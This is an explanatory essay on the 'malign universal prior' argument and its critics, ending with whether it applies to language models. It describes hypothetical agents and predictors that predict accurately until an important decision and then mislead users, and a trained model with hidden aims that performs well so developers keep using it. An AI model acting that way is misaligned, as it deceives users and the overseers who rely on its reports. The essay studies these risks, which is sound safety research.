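Nobody can compute the universal prior exactly. Adding up the weights requires knowing which programs will eventually output x, and no general method can tell whether a program that has run for a long time without output will produce x later or run forever. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor can learn to predict every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, a program can run it and, at each step, output a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it.

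Programs can approximate the universal prior more and more closely as they run, but there is no general way to tell how close a program's prediction is at any given moment. Sterkenburg concludes that a truly universal prediction method can't exist. Christiano's argument is therefore about an ideal that real predictors could at most resemble.

### Christiano's argument step by step

Christiano set out the argument in a blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?* He imagined that in 2020 somebody connects a camera to an AI, conditions the universal prior on the camera's data, and uses the predictions to make economically significant decisions. The argument has five steps:

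1. Short programs can describe whole universes. Christiano guesses that Turing machines, a simple formal model of a computer, can probably run a universe rich enough for life with only two to four internal states.
2. Some of these universes produce agents. Life evolves somewhere and spreads, and since running time costs nothing, the program can continue until agents control most of the universe.
3. Some of the agents learn that others predict with the universal prior. They also discover that their own physics is simple, so a program that describes their universe has noticeable weight. If that program's output depends on what the agents do, they can affect the predictions of anyone who uses the prior.
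4. The agents find an output channel they can control. A program that runs a universe also needs a rule for which part of it to output. In a universe made of cells, for example, the rule might be to output the state of one particular cell every thousand steps. The agents can work out which rules are simplest and write their message in the places those rules would read.
5. The agents predict correctly until they reach a decision worth influencing. A program keeps its weight as long as its output matches the data. When the data reach the decision, the agents change the message to suit their own aims.

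*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* quotes Christiano's description of how the agents decide whose data to predict. They search the universes they care about for places where somebody uses the prior to make important decisions. They favor places where the user's version of the prior gives a lot of weight to the agents' universe, because they have the most influence there. Then they choose one of these places at random and write out the data they expect its predictor to see.

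Each possible result of that random choice belongs to a different program, because the program includes the random bits that determine it. If the agents choose somebody else's camera, their output soon fails to match our data, so conditioning on our data leaves only the programs in which they chose ours. The agents don't need luck or any contact with us. But the random bits lengthen the program, so its weight falls as the number of possible targets grows.

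Xu argues that a program can predict correctly a million times and then mislead its user without containing an instruction to change its behavior. Such an instruction would make it longer than a program that simply keeps predicting correctly. The program only has to include the agents' physics and a rule for reading the output. The agents evolve while the program runs and form the plan to mislead somebody themselves, so the plan adds nothing to the program's length except the bits needed to select a history in which some agents have such a plan.

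In 2021, Christiano retold the argument as a story in a comment on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a critique by the researcher Michael Cohen. The agents in the story are our own descendants, who discover that a Turing machine with 22 states describes all of physics. They begin to suspect that they exist only because somebody elsewhere is thinking about the universal prior. If there is a 1% chance that they decide to act on this suspicion, selecting the case in which they do adds only about 7 bits to the program, since 2^7 is 128.

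They devote a billion billion years of work to finding out which civilizations use the prior and how. They don't know which rule will read their universe, so they try many kinds of signal at once, including extreme high-energy experiments, enormous structures and vast numbers of cameras, and never find out whether any of them work.

### What Xu adds

Xu's post develops Christiano's argument through examples. One example uses the universal prior to predict what a person will type next. One program simulates the person and their surroundings. Another simulates the whole Earth and reads what that person types, and a third does the same with the whole universe from its beginning. A fourth simulates a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and reads the typing from their simulation.

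The program that simulates only the person is the fastest, but it may not be the shortest. Describing the person's brain and room would take many bits, whereas the universe may have started in a state that is easy to describe. A program that simulates the universe from that state needs extra bits to locate the person, but it could still be shorter overall. If the other universe is simpler than ours, the program that simulates that universe could be shorter still.

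Xu compares this to an invented programming language called python^10, in which every letter of a command must be typed ten times. Printing "Hello, world!" this way takes 67 characters. But Python also has a command called exec, which runs any text in quotation marks as a program, and letters inside quotation marks don't have to be repeated. Typing exec the long way and putting the ordinary command in quotation marks takes 66 characters. In a long program, the same trick would save thousands of characters, so the shortest python^10 programs are nearly all Python programs inside an exec command. Any safety features that python^10 had and Python lacked would then protect almost none of these programs.

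As with simulated copies of a predictor, a program that reaches our data through another universe distorts the predictions only if somebody there interferes. Even without interference, the predictor would be wrong about what the world is made of. No observation could correct this, because programs gain weight only by matching the data.

Xu estimates the length of such a program using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbors are on. The rules are simple, but patterns in the grid can carry out any computation. Programmers competing to write short code have written the game in as few as 6 bytes in one language and 96 in another. Xu allows about 8 bytes for an eight-by-eight starting pattern from which intelligent life might evolve, and at most 2 for a rule such as reading one cell at very long intervals. With the 6-byte version, the total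 is around 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and Xu suggests a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate. Ten cells are enough for a pattern that grows forever, but nobody has shown that any pattern this small leads to life. The shortest versions of the game are also written in languages that happen to suit it. Xu deliberately uses the shortest length, because the agents can concentrate on users whose language makes the agents' universe short to describe.

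Xu also explains how agents might choose an output channel. In principle, we could influence a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, outputs 1 if there is a cubic meter of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. But that program is so complicated that it has almost no weight in the universal prior, so influencing it would achieve very little. Agents in the Game of Life would do better to control cells near the ones that were on at the start, because a short rule can pick those out. Controlling a very small region might be enough.

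### Counting bits on each side

The universal prior contains many hypotheses that fit the camera's data, so the agents matter only if their hypothesis is short compared with the others. One of these, the direct hypothesis, is a program that runs our universe and reads the data from the camera. It needs bits to specify our laws of physics and starting state, and more bits to find the camera and turn what happens inside it into a string of 0s and 1s.

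The difficulty of finding the camera is easy to overlook. One reviewer of Xu's post illustrates it with a story about a being summoned by wizards. The being works out the laws of the world but still wonders why it is the summoned being and not a milkmaid in a nearby village. The laws don't explain this, but simulators who wanted to reproduce that being's point of view in particular would explain it well. Similarly, the laws of physics describe everything that happens on Earth but don't single out one camera. Christiano points out that the program would have to find a pattern of magnetization on part of a hard drive that is moving rapidly through space. The agents, who know that somebody may be reading their universe, can put their message wherever it is easiest to find.

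But the agents' hypothesis needs bits to specify which prediction the agents chose to influence. Christiano thinks the number of bits could be fairly small, because the agents choose only among predictions worth influencing. If there are a quadrillion of those, specifying one takes about 50 bits, whereas a rule that could read from any place in the universe has far more places to choose among.

Xu makes a similar point, known as the "anthropic update." Perhaps only one universe in a million to a billion uses a version of the prior that favors the agents, and perhaps only one decision in a thousand is important. Agents who focus on the important decisions in those universes can give them a billion to a trillion times more weight, which saves the agents 30 to 40 bits.

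The following numbers are invented to show how the totals work:

| Direct hypothesis | Bits | Agents' hypothesis | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our physics and starting state | 150 | Their physics and starting state | 140 |
| Finding and reading the camera | 120 | Output channel | 60 |
| | | Decision to try | 10 |
| | | Choice of target | 50 |
| Total | 270 | Total | 260 |

The agents' total is 10 bits shorter, so their hypothesis has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight. If there are no other hypotheses, the predictor gives it a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%.

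More data wouldn't change this as long as the agents predicted as well as the direct hypothesis. Both would lose the same fraction of their weight whenever something happened by chance, so the ratio would still be 1,024 after a billion observations. When the agents changed their message, the predictor would be almost certain of whatever they wrote. If the true data then arrived, the agents' hypothesis would be ruled out and the predictor would rely on the direct one. The predictor would still be within the limit on errors, but one error might be enough for the agents' purposes.

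Small changes to the table reverse the result. The table gives the decision to try 10 bits, which corresponds to about one civilization in a thousand trying. If only one in a million would, the decision takes 20 bits and the two hypotheses have equal weight. If the output channel also takes 80 bits instead of 60, the direct hypothesis has about a million times the weight of the hypothesis with agents.

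Xu tries to avoid such a close comparison by noting how much information the predictor conditions on. The data have to show that somebody is using the universal prior, that the decision is important and that the user chose a particular language. Xu guesses that this takes at least a million bytes, of which the agents' universe uses between 10 and 1,000. But the programs' relative weight depends on the difference between their total lengths. A net increase of 16 bytes in the agents' program would reduce its weight by a factor of 2^128, even if both programs were a million bytes long.

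Estimates of how many bits the agents actually need differ widely. Christiano thought the agents could plausibly start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the prior's weight among programs that do anything interesting. Those fractions correspond to about 20 and 30 bits. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Cohen estimated 96 bits: 18 for agents to emerge, 18 for the universe's output not to start before they are ready, 40 for a good guess at the output channel, 15 for the decision to copy important data, and 5 for the decision to mislead somebody eventually.

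Cohen compared this total with the length of a program that is shorter than the direct hypothesis and involves no agents. The program looks for data on which somebody will base important decisions and reproduces that data. It saves as many bits on the choice of target as the agents do, and Cohen estimated its length at about 30 bits. On those figures, the agents' hypothesis is 66 bits longer and has almost no influence.

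Christiano replied that the last two items in Cohen's estimate, 20 bits together, imply that only one civilization in a million would try to influence the prior, which he found surprisingly low but not totally indefensible. He also doubted that any rule for finding important data could be shorter than a rule for finding something that agents had built to be found. Cohen then lowered the estimate for the output channel from 40 bits to 25, which still left a gap of 51 bits. Since each bit is a factor of two, that gap is a ratio of more than a thousand trillion, which neither had any way to measure.

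### What an AI-free condition does to the programs

If a user gives this kind of predictor a history in which humanity bans machine learning, the predictor rules out every program whose output doesn't begin with that history. Many of the remaining programs simulate a universe like ours in which people agree to the ban, but others simulate a different universe where agents write the same history into their output channel. The history restricts only what a program outputs, so a program can output two thousand years of newspapers that never mention AI while simulating a galaxy full of AIs.

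The condition can also increase the agents' share, as it did for simulators, but here we express each probability in bits. Suppose the direct hypothesis starts 5 bits shorter than the agents' hypothesis, which gives the agents' hypothesis a probability of 1/33, or about 3%. If people would adopt the ban in only one history in a thousand, the direct hypothesis needs about 10 more bits to account for it. If the agents have a one in eight chance of writing such a history, their hypothesis needs only 3 more bits. It is then 2 bits shorter than the direct one, which gives it four times the weight and a probability of 80%.

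The agents would have their own reason to target a request for an alignment textbook. In Xu's example, they would want to influence someone's decision about which program to write and run next, because that person might then run a program containing the agents' own minds, which would let them enter our universe. A textbook on how to build a powerful AI comes close to answering the question of which program to write.

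Even a user who could condition on facts instead of reports would run into this problem. The predicted world might truly contain no AI, because the agents live somewhere else. To avoid the problem, the user would have to exclude all programs that contain agents. But this would also exclude the programs that correctly describe our own universe, because people are agents too.

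## How well does the malign universal prior argument withstand its objections?

Critics of Christiano's argument rarely dispute that some short programs contain agents. Most think the agents would fail at a later step, such as finding an output channel they can control, or wouldn't bother to try. The debate has run for about eight years on the discussion site LessWrong, which collects the main posts on a page called *Malign Prior Arguments*.

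### Finding the output channel

In 2018, a critic posting as X4vier objected that a program needs extra bits to read from the agents' channel. A very short program will usually start its output at the beginning of its universe's history, long before there is any life, so a program that waits for the agents and then reads what they write has to be longer. Christiano replied that the direct hypothesis has the same problem, because a program that runs our universe also has to wait billions of years until somebody builds the camera, and then read from that one device. The hypothesis whose channel takes fewer bits to describe has the advantage, and Christiano found it hard to see how that channel could be the camera, since nobody designed it to be easy for a program to find.

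X4vier accepted the comparison but noticed that the argument now needed a large difference between the two sides, because finding the channel accounts for nearly all the length of the direct hypothesis. Christiano replied that the agents can choose both their channel and their targets, and X4vier eventually agreed.

Cohen's 2021 critique raised the harder problem that the agents can't learn anything about their output channel. In its Turing machine, the universe and everyone in it exist on the work tapes, which serve as memory, while the output goes onto a separate tape that the machine writes but never reads. Nothing on the output tape can affect the work tapes, so no experiment inside the universe could reveal how the output works. Suppose the agents have worked out everything else about their machine. If it has two work tapes, an input tape, 10 internal states and only 0s and 1s on the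 tapes, it can be in 80 different situations, and in each one it may write a 0, write a 1 or write nothing. That leaves 3^80 equally likely sets of output instructions, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, and intelligence wouldn't help the agents guess which set their machine uses.

Christiano replied that the direct hypothesis faces the same uncertainty. For every machine that writes the camera's data, another swaps the 0s and 1s, which halves the weight of both hypotheses and leaves their ratio unchanged. Printing what a camera sees takes a machine with many extra states, so none of the 3^80 sets of instructions would do it. The fair comparison is with other enlarged machines, which might read something the agents can control, and the agents can write in many places at once. Suppose one enlarged machine in a billion reads the most energetic events in its universe, and one in a trillion reads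 a particular camera on Earth. Agents who control those events then start with a thousand times the camera's weight, before any reduction for their choice of target.

A wrong guess about the machine also does the agents little harm. Suppose they encode their message in photons of two frequencies, one for 1 and one for 0. A machine that reads the frequencies the other way will print the message inverted. Its output fails to match the user's data from the first bit, so the predictor discards that program long before the misleading part. Cohen eventually accepted that agents could make a string more likely to appear in the output by writing it somewhere in their world, but still thought their control would be extremely limited and imprecise.

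I think Christiano has the stronger argument. Cohen is right that nearly all the agents' guesses about the channel will be wrong, but the bit count already penalizes them for that. It is unclear whether the penalty is large enough. Nobody has written either of the programs being compared, but Cohen's very preliminary guess was that the rival program without agents, which searches for important data, would be within 8 to 15 bits of one that searches for signals agents have left on purpose. A difference of that size changes a program's prior weight by a factor of between 256 and about 33,000, which is enough to decide who controls the prediction.

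### What the agents pay

X4vier also doubted that the agents would find the project worthwhile. They would have to simulate many kinds of universe, find the users who matter and study their own physics, all for a small influence over a distant civilization's beliefs. They might prefer to use the computing power for something they value directly, such as simulating happy copies of themselves. Christiano answered that the agents need to do the calculations only once and can then send the result through many channels.

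The agents can also save resources by acting rarely. Cohen objected that someone who buys a $100 pair of shoes with a probability of 1% spends $1 on average, but also gets the shoes only one time in a hundred. Christiano replied that influence over a prediction doesn't shrink in proportion. If the agents' hypothesis has 1,000 times the weight of the direct one, its probability is 99.9%. If the agents toss a coin to decide whether to take part, their hypothesis's weight halves, but its probability falls only to 99.8%. If they take part in one case in a thousand, its probability is still 50%, and they use a thousandth of the resources.

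This works only when the agents have more weight than they need, and Christiano acknowledged that it could fail if other agents were competing for the same prediction. X4vier expected such competition and thought each group would end up with very little. Christiano responded that if nobody manipulated the prior, the first agents to try would gain a great deal, so somebody would try. If so many agents were already trying that the gains had become small, the prior would already be malign. By this argument, manipulators would keep joining until they held most of the probability.

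But most of the probability could belong to manipulators with different goals, whose effects would partly cancel out, as with rival simulators. Christiano expects the manipulators to avoid this by agreeing to use their influence for a compromise, but he describes that expectation as a minority view.

Cohen also argued that the agents would be afraid to mislead anyone. If they believed that they existed only as long as their output matched somebody's data, they would expect a false prediction to end their existence. Cohen guessed that for every civilization that influenced its output to mislead, 31 would do so only to survive. But this reduces the misleading agents' weight in the prior by just 5 bits. Christiano also thought the fear was misplaced, because a user who reasons about the universal prior doesn't run all the programs in it and therefore has no running simulation to switch off.

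Christiano conceded to X4vier that the true universal prior, conditioned on real data, might be benign, and this may do more damage to the argument. The agents have to predict our data as well as the direct hypothesis does, and the best predictions may require an exact simulation of our history, which would take a huge amount of computation. If the agents used an imitation that took less computation, their hypothesis would lose a little weight with each observation. As with simulators who invent a record, these small losses could add up to far more than the few tens of bits that the two sides were arguing about. However, a real predictor that could only reason about the prior couldn't tell an exact history from a good imitation, so it might still expect the agents' message.

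### A prior nobody can compute

In 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist asked which universes the agents are supposed to search. The agents live in a universe that a program can run, so they can simulate only universes of that kind, and nobody in those universes can compute the universal prior. Any user the agents find must rely on a computable substitute. The agents' behavior affects the true prior, because the program that contains them is one term in the sum, but they can't compute that prior to see which effects they would want. They can study the substitute, but they may have no influence over it.

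The malign universal prior argument may not apply to predictors built for practical use. People who build them care about speed, so they would probably favor fast programs, and a program that simulates billions of irrelevant galaxies before it outputs anything is extremely slow.

Even if the substitute includes the agents' program, the agents have trouble working out what to write. To see what the user's predictor will do, they have to simulate the user's universe, including the predictor, which simulates the agents' universe. Each layer runs more slowly than the one around it. By the time the agents' simulation reaches the moment when the predictor reads their message, they will have written that message long ago and can no longer change it.

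One commenter replied with the example of a government that consults ten experts. An expert can gain influence by guessing which signals the officials will trust, without building a copy of the government and hiring copies of the other nine. In general, steering a process can take much less computing than running it. nostalgebraist had already granted that this might be so, but thought that the whole argument depends on whether it is, and that presentations of the argument never address the question.

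The two also disagreed about whether it is safe to pretend that the agents know the prior exactly. nostalgebraist compared this to fluid dynamics, where a calculation that leaves out the thin boundary layer around an airplane wing gets the large-scale result wrong, however thin the layer is. Here, agents with an approximate prior would be reasoning about agents with a rougher one, who reason about others with a rougher one still, and nobody has shown that this series converges. The commenter pointed out that some chess programs play well even though they assume that both players will move at random after the first few moves, which suggests that rough models of the deeper levels can be good enough.

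Christiano and others had worked on reflective oracles, a mathematical device for handling such loops. A reflective oracle answers questions about systems that contain it by giving probabilities that are consistent with its own effects. Another participant doubted that this would help the agents. If they looked up their own future message and then wrote the opposite, the only consistent answer would be a coin toss. If they wrote whatever the oracle predicted, many answers would be consistent and nothing would determine which one they got. The commenter countered that if only two of 2^100 possible messages were consistent, the agents would still have communicated 99 bits. Both agreed that settling the question would require a formal model, which nobody had.

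nostalgebraist's objection succeeds against the argument as Christiano first told it, with agents who search for people using the real universal prior. It does less against a predictor that merely reasons about simulators. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers a penalty on slow programs and explains why it may not help. A program can be both short and fast if it reasons abstractly about what simulators would do instead of running their universe. One commenter there asked whether such a program would still have to simulate the aliens to find out what they wanted to show. It might, if their choice depended on details of their history, but a rough guess at their common interests would take much less. This is close to Matolcsi's version of the argument.

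### Predictoria and Adversaria

Cole Wyeth at first rejected the argument, and explains a partial change of mind in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). In Wyeth's version, a universe called Predictoria contains somebody who uses the universal prior. Another simple universe, Adversaria, contains a civilization that simulates places like Predictoria and interferes in the simulations just after important decisions. Wyeth originally objected that the direct hypothesis and the Adversaria hypothesis must both pick out one planet and one predictor in Predictoria, but the Adversaria hypothesis must also specify a second universe.

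The researcher Wei Dai replied that the second universe might add no length to the hypothesis. If both universes have the same laws of physics and differ only in their starting conditions, the direct hypothesis must specify the laws, Predictoria's starting conditions and a pointer to the planet. The other hypothesis must specify the same laws, Adversaria's starting conditions and a pointer to one of the simulations. It doesn't have to describe the simulations or the technology behind them, because those develop as the program runs. The two hypotheses could then be almost equal in length, and Adversaria could run a trillion simulations.

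The last step is weaker than it looks, because picking out one simulation among a trillion equally accessible ones takes about 40 bits, which cancels the trillionfold gain. Wyeth similarly told another commenter that a civilization running a trillion simulations doesn't get a trillion times the weight of one running a single simulation. Copies add influence only if they make it more likely that a short pointer picks out one of them.

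Wyeth's mind was changed by a series of conversations at a conference about how the universal prior treats its own situation. A person knows that anything making predictions about our universe is part of that universe and runs on some physical object. The universal prior doesn't assume this, so under it the data could just as well come from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust. The direct hypothesis therefore has to use bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to a thinking machine. Adversaria's civilization cares only about influencing decision makers, so its simulations are already limited to such places. Wyeth isn't sure that this saves more bits than are needed to specify Adversaria's physics, but thinks the two are close enough that the argument isn't obviously mistaken.

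Wyeth compares the malign prior argument with an argument for God: it is surprising to be a conscious being instead of a rock, so perhaps a conscious being who takes an interest in us created the universe, and we had better do what He wants. Most people see that this reasoning goes wrong somewhere. Solomonoff's method gives such an argument more weight than we would, because it assigns a low probability to its own running inside a machine. A comment on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* also attributes the danger to a predictor that treats itself as outside the world it predicts, and concludes that a speed penalty wouldn't remove the danger.

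Wyeth still expects Adversaria's influence to fade. A complete hypothesis has to specify when the interference happens, and only a limited number of moments have short descriptions. At most about two million moments, for example, can be described in 20 bits or fewer. Each time one of them passes without interference, the predictor rules out the hypothesis that specified it, and the remaining hypotheses are longer. Wei Dai had argued that simulators could avoid this loss by abandoning each simulation after interfering and starting another from an untouched copy. That keeps up the number of simulations, but a program still has to specify which simulation it is reading, and therefore when that simulation departs from reality. Wyeth's argument seems right in the long run, but the influence may take a very long time to fade. Wyeth grants that fear of Adversaria could influence Predictoria for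 many years, particularly around important moments.

Adversaria must also be a simple universe where intelligent life arises naturally, since a program with a built-in description of intelligence could use that description to find the predictor directly. Life has to arise fairly early. In Christiano's argument the program can run as long as necessary, but picking an arbitrary step out of 10^30 takes about 100 bits, so the simulations must take place at a time with a short description. The civilization must have plenty of computing power, care a great deal about universes it can never visit, and perhaps coordinate with others like itself. Predictoria must be able to reason about all this. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

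### "It's not a big deal"

The title of Charlie Steiner's LessWrong post, "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal.", expresses a view that one can hold while accepting every step of Christiano's argument. A reviewer of Xu's post gave a reason for this view. In the long run, no computable method predicts better than the universal prior in any computable world, so agents can't keep misleading a user without losing their weight. The problem must therefore go away if the user supplies enough data before asking anything important, although nobody can calculate how much is enough.

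This holds for agents who interfere often, but not for agents who wait for one crucial question. A question about a world without AI suits them especially well because no later observation can contradict the answer. They could give the user a misleading answer, then go on predicting real events correctly and keep all their weight for the next question.

A similar problem survives in a computable version of the universal prior, discussed in the comments on Wyeth's post. This version considers only programs below a fixed length and running time, and its errors have the same kind of limit relative to the best program it considers. The time limit would exclude nearly every program that simulates a whole universe, probably including the one that describes ours, along with the agents in those universes. But the search could still find a compact program that predicts by reasoning and has aims of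 its own. Such a program could choose its mistakes carefully, or give false answers only about hypothetical situations that nobody was likely to bring about. The commenter who raised this problem offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining why the limit on errors rules it out. Another commenter pointed to the proof of the limit, but the proof covers only the total error.

### Which universal prior?

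All these comparisons of program length depend on the choice of programming language, or equivalently of universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any program. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes this choice as a big open question with no answer in sight. Changing the machine can lengthen a program only by a bounded amount, which is enough to prove limits on total error. But the bound doesn't help settle the malign prior argument, because the two sides disagree over a few tens of bits and the bound could be hundreds.

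A designer could choose a language that leaves the agents almost no influence over the universal prior. Suppose any program that starts with a 0 means "run our physics and read this camera", and every program in an ordinary language keeps its meaning but gets a 1 in front. The direct hypothesis then needs 1 bit, plus whatever it takes to record chance events, while the agents' hypothesis becomes 1 bit longer. The result is still a valid universal prior, but the designer must already know the laws of physics, the starting state of the universe and the location of the camera. An equally valid language could reserve the 0 for Adversaria instead.

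So whether the universal prior is malign depends on the machine used to define it. Christiano's argument partly allows for this, because the agents look for users whose choice of machine favors them. His claim is about the average over all the places where somebody uses the prior to make important decisions. Across those places, no method could predict better than one that reproduced the actual mixture of data the users feed in, which is what the agents try to do. Their share of the probability should therefore grow on average as data arrive. Cohen objected that this applies only to agents who already control their output, and their initial share may be tiny. Even if Christiano is right about the average, a user who chose an unusual machine could be safe.

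Universal priors depend on the choice of programming language, and nobody can compute them. Common responses are that different universal priors come to agree as data accumulate, and that computable approximations exist. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that these responses conflict, because the approximations don't always converge.

Two approximations of the same ideal can disagree no matter how much data they see, as Putnam's construction shows. For any computable approximation A, it produces a program that generates data on which A never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half. A second approximation, B, with enough computing time to include that program among its hypotheses, becomes almost certain of each next bit on the same data.

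For the malign prior argument, this means that a result about the ideal doesn't automatically carry over to real machines. Two careful approximations could give the agents very different weights, and those weights might never converge as more data arrive. Even exact priors are guaranteed to agree only on predictions along the data that actually arrive, which doesn't cover a question conditioned on a very improbable history.

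### Why would the agents write anything?

By the end of the exchange with Cohen, Christiano thought the comparison of channels strongly favored the agents, and was mainly unsure whether sophisticated civilizations would want to influence the prior at all. Usually nobody runs the agents' program. A user only reasons about the prior, so the agents' message matters only if the user's reasoning reflects what they would write. An agent that cares only about what its actions cause would therefore have no reason to write anything. Christiano accepts that if few agents reason acausally, their weight falls accordingly, and that if none do, the argument breaks down.

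One case gives more ordinary agents a motive to influence the prior. Suppose users simulate young civilizations to see whether they commit to influencing the prior, then base their predictions on the results. A civilization that might be in one of these simulations can causally affect the users' beliefs by making that commitment. Christiano thought this might be the most robust version of the argument.

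In the discussion of the 2024 post, nostalgebraist suggested that the right kind of acausal reasoning would persuade agents to leave the universal prior alone. Agents inside a program also rely on something like this prior to work out what kind of universe they live in. If they decide to write misleading messages, they should expect others who reason the same way to do so too, and to mislead them in turn. Agents who realize that their choices are correlated would refrain, because everyone would be better off if nobody wrote such messages. Users could then trust the prior.

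Another commenter agreed that there might be little tampering, but argued that this was because sensible agents would anticipate the trick and ignore such messages, making them pointless to send. On that view, naive users would still be worth targeting if there were enough of them.

nostalgebraist's argument requires both sides to face the same choice. A predictor with no aim beyond accuracy makes no such choice, so it can't take part in a mutual agreement to refrain, and the agents don't risk retaliation from it. It is the kind of naive user that the other commenter had in mind. Some commenters on Wyeth's post thought that an agent with a better decision theory could refuse to be influenced, but others replied that malign hypotheses would seem to the agent like ordinary beliefs about the world, and it needs beliefs before it can decide anything. For a pure predictor, beliefs are all there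 is. Whether designers could build in such a refusal is a separate question.

Wyeth suspects that caring about all mathematically possible universes is a philosophical mistake, but doesn't argue for this. If it is a mistake, civilizations advanced enough to influence the prior may also be wise enough not to try.

The two sides largely agree that short programs can contain agents, that such programs have some weight whatever their running time, and that a limit on total error leaves room for one well-timed false prediction. They disagree about whether the agents have more weight than the direct hypothesis. The answer depends on how many bits it takes to specify the agents' physics and output channel and to match our data exactly, and on the user's choice of machine. Nobody knows any of these to within the few bits that would matter. Whether the agents would write anything to the channel depends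 mostly on how they reason about people who only imagine them, and decision theorists disagree about how they should reason.

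## Do the arguments apply to today's language models?

Nobody has built a predictor that runs on the universal prior. Language models are neural networks, and training adjusts the numbers that make up the network a little at a time so that it predicts the next word better. Whether the worries about hidden AIs and outside simulators apply to a language model depends on how much it can compute and on what it has learned to model as the source of its data.

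### Two ideas of the camera

Hubinger and colleagues contrast two kinds of predictor. One has a fixed, physical idea of its camera, such as "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022". It may be unsure about details, such as how strictly the developers filtered the pages, but it considers only processes in the physical world. The other, a general inductor, considers every process that could have produced its data.

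A general inductor and a predictor with a physical camera would make the same predictions nearly all the time. They differ when someone elsewhere runs simulations. To a general inductor, nine simulated copies of its data stream are nine more candidates for the source, which is how anthropic capture begins. A predictor with a physical camera could represent the copies accurately and still give them no weight, because a simulated website isn't one of the websites it is predicting. Across all ten predictors, the real one and its nine simulated copies, this approach would often be wrong, but it would be right for the one with real users.

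A physical camera gives no protection against a hidden AI in the predicted world. That AI publishes on the real websites, so a predictor that tracks those websites has to allow for it. Whether the camera is physical matters only for AIs outside the predicted world, including the agents in the malign universal prior argument.

### Which one does training favor?

Hubinger and colleagues suspect that the general inductor is simpler to learn. During training, the network gets only the camera's output, and many rules could have produced it. To model a physical camera, the network must store which sources count and what to do in odd cases, such as a future in which nobody is left to collect data. A general inductor only has to look for whatever process best fits the data. If training tends to find solutions that are simple to specify, it may well find the general inductor.

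An agent with its own aims could be simpler still. It would predict well only so that its developers kept using it. It would need no built-in idea of how its data arise, because it could work out at any moment which answer served it best. Hubinger and colleagues think training a predictor is less likely to produce such an agent than training a system to satisfy human preferences. Their reason is that guessing the next word is so simple a goal that switching to another would barely simplify the network. They suggest collecting the training data as simply as possible, so that the right camera is easy to specify. But filtering out AI-written text makes the camera more complicated, so this precaution against hidden AIs could make a general inductor more likely.

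The opposing argument is that training for next-word accuracy never rewards a network for representing simulations. A network has limited capacity, and any it uses to track possible simulators is unavailable for grammar or facts. Hubinger and colleagues reply that the network may represent simulators anyway. If it learns a very general method of searching for explanations, simulations will be among the explanations it finds, whether or not they ever improved its predictions.

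Training may do little to rule out a general inductor that predicts interference from a simulator. Suppose the inductor assigns a millionth of its probability at every word to the chance that a simulator steps in. Its loss rises by about 1.4 millionths of a bit per word, compared with a loss of one bit for an even choice between two words, so training would push against this habit only very weakly. Now suppose the inductor predicts interference only when somebody asks how to build a powerful AI and is about to act on the answer. If no such moment occurs in the training text, the habit adds no loss, and training doesn't favor a predictor with a physical camera over this inductor. The outcome then depends on which of the two is easier for a network to learn, and nobody knows how to measure that from the outside.

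It also matters whether a predictor learns that it is a model in training. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that knowing this helps very little with guessing the next word. Jacob Pfau, commenting on the online version of their work, thought this was somewhat inconsistent with their concern about simulations, and that the benefit would grow as developers cleaned their data more thoroughly. For example, if developers delete duplicates, a passage the network has already seen is less likely to come up again, and a network that knows about the cleaning can use that to predict better. Hubinger answered that such knowledge does help in pretraining, the first stage of training, but less than it helps systems that act in the world and get rewarded for the results.

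Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found a difference of this kind between the stages in *From Simulation to Enaction*. They measured how uncertain Meta's Llama-3.1-70B was about each next word as it read answers to 20 prompts, some written by its own assistant version and some by four other companies' models. The assistant version, which had received further training after pretraining, was much less uncertain when it read its own answers. The base version, which had only been pretrained, showed no such gap. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the base version hadn't written any of the answers. But when they had the version of another model, OLMo-3, from each stage of training read its own text, the gap was again essentially absent in the base model and appeared after the first stage of further training.

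This fits their view that pretraining gives a model no reason to track its own outputs, since those outputs never affect what it reads next. It is mild evidence against the idea that pretraining alone produces a system that reasons about which predictor it is. A base model may still know things about itself that don't show up as lower uncertainty. *Me, Myself, and AI* (2024) tested 19 models on their knowledge of themselves and their circumstances. All of them beat chance, including a version of GPT-4 that had only been pretrained, and the best scored 54%, compared with 27.4% for guessing.

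### What a network can compute

The malign universal prior argument relies on programs that can run for billions of years without being penalized for it. A language model performs a fixed amount of arithmetic for each word and then has to output something. Under the generous assumption that a network does 10¹⁴ operations per word and writes a million words of reasoning before it answers, it does 10²⁰ operations in total. Bostrom's lower estimate for simulating the mental life of everyone who has ever lived was 10³³ operations, ten trillion times as many. A civilization is therefore not going to evolve inside a language model and take over its predictions.

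The same limit applies to the outputs users want. A current model asked for the textbook from the year 4000 will write something that looks like one but lacks most of the benefit Jermyn hoped for.

Reasoning about simulators takes far less computation than being one. A model can work out in a few sentences that a future AI might run copies of it, and people have published a lot of this reasoning, including most of the arguments about hidden AIs. A model can also use what it has only read about. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 on a written description of a test, with no examples of anyone taking it, and then gave the models the test. The models could pass only when the researchers had added varied versions of the training text, and larger models did better.

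A network could in principle read about simulators and later predict as though they were interfering. But a model that can write a good essay on the simulation argument may never apply it when predicting the next line of a newspaper, just as most philosophers who teach the argument don't act on it in daily life. Models that write out their reasoning before answering have more room to apply the argument, but they have usually had much more training after pretraining.

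### A neural network's prior

A neural network also has a prior, in the sense that its design and training procedure favor some behaviors over others before it has seen any data. Some researchers conjecture that training roughly updates this prior by Bayes' rule, but nobody has proved it. Unlike the universal prior, a network's prior limits running time as well as size, so a short program that takes a billion years to run has no weight.

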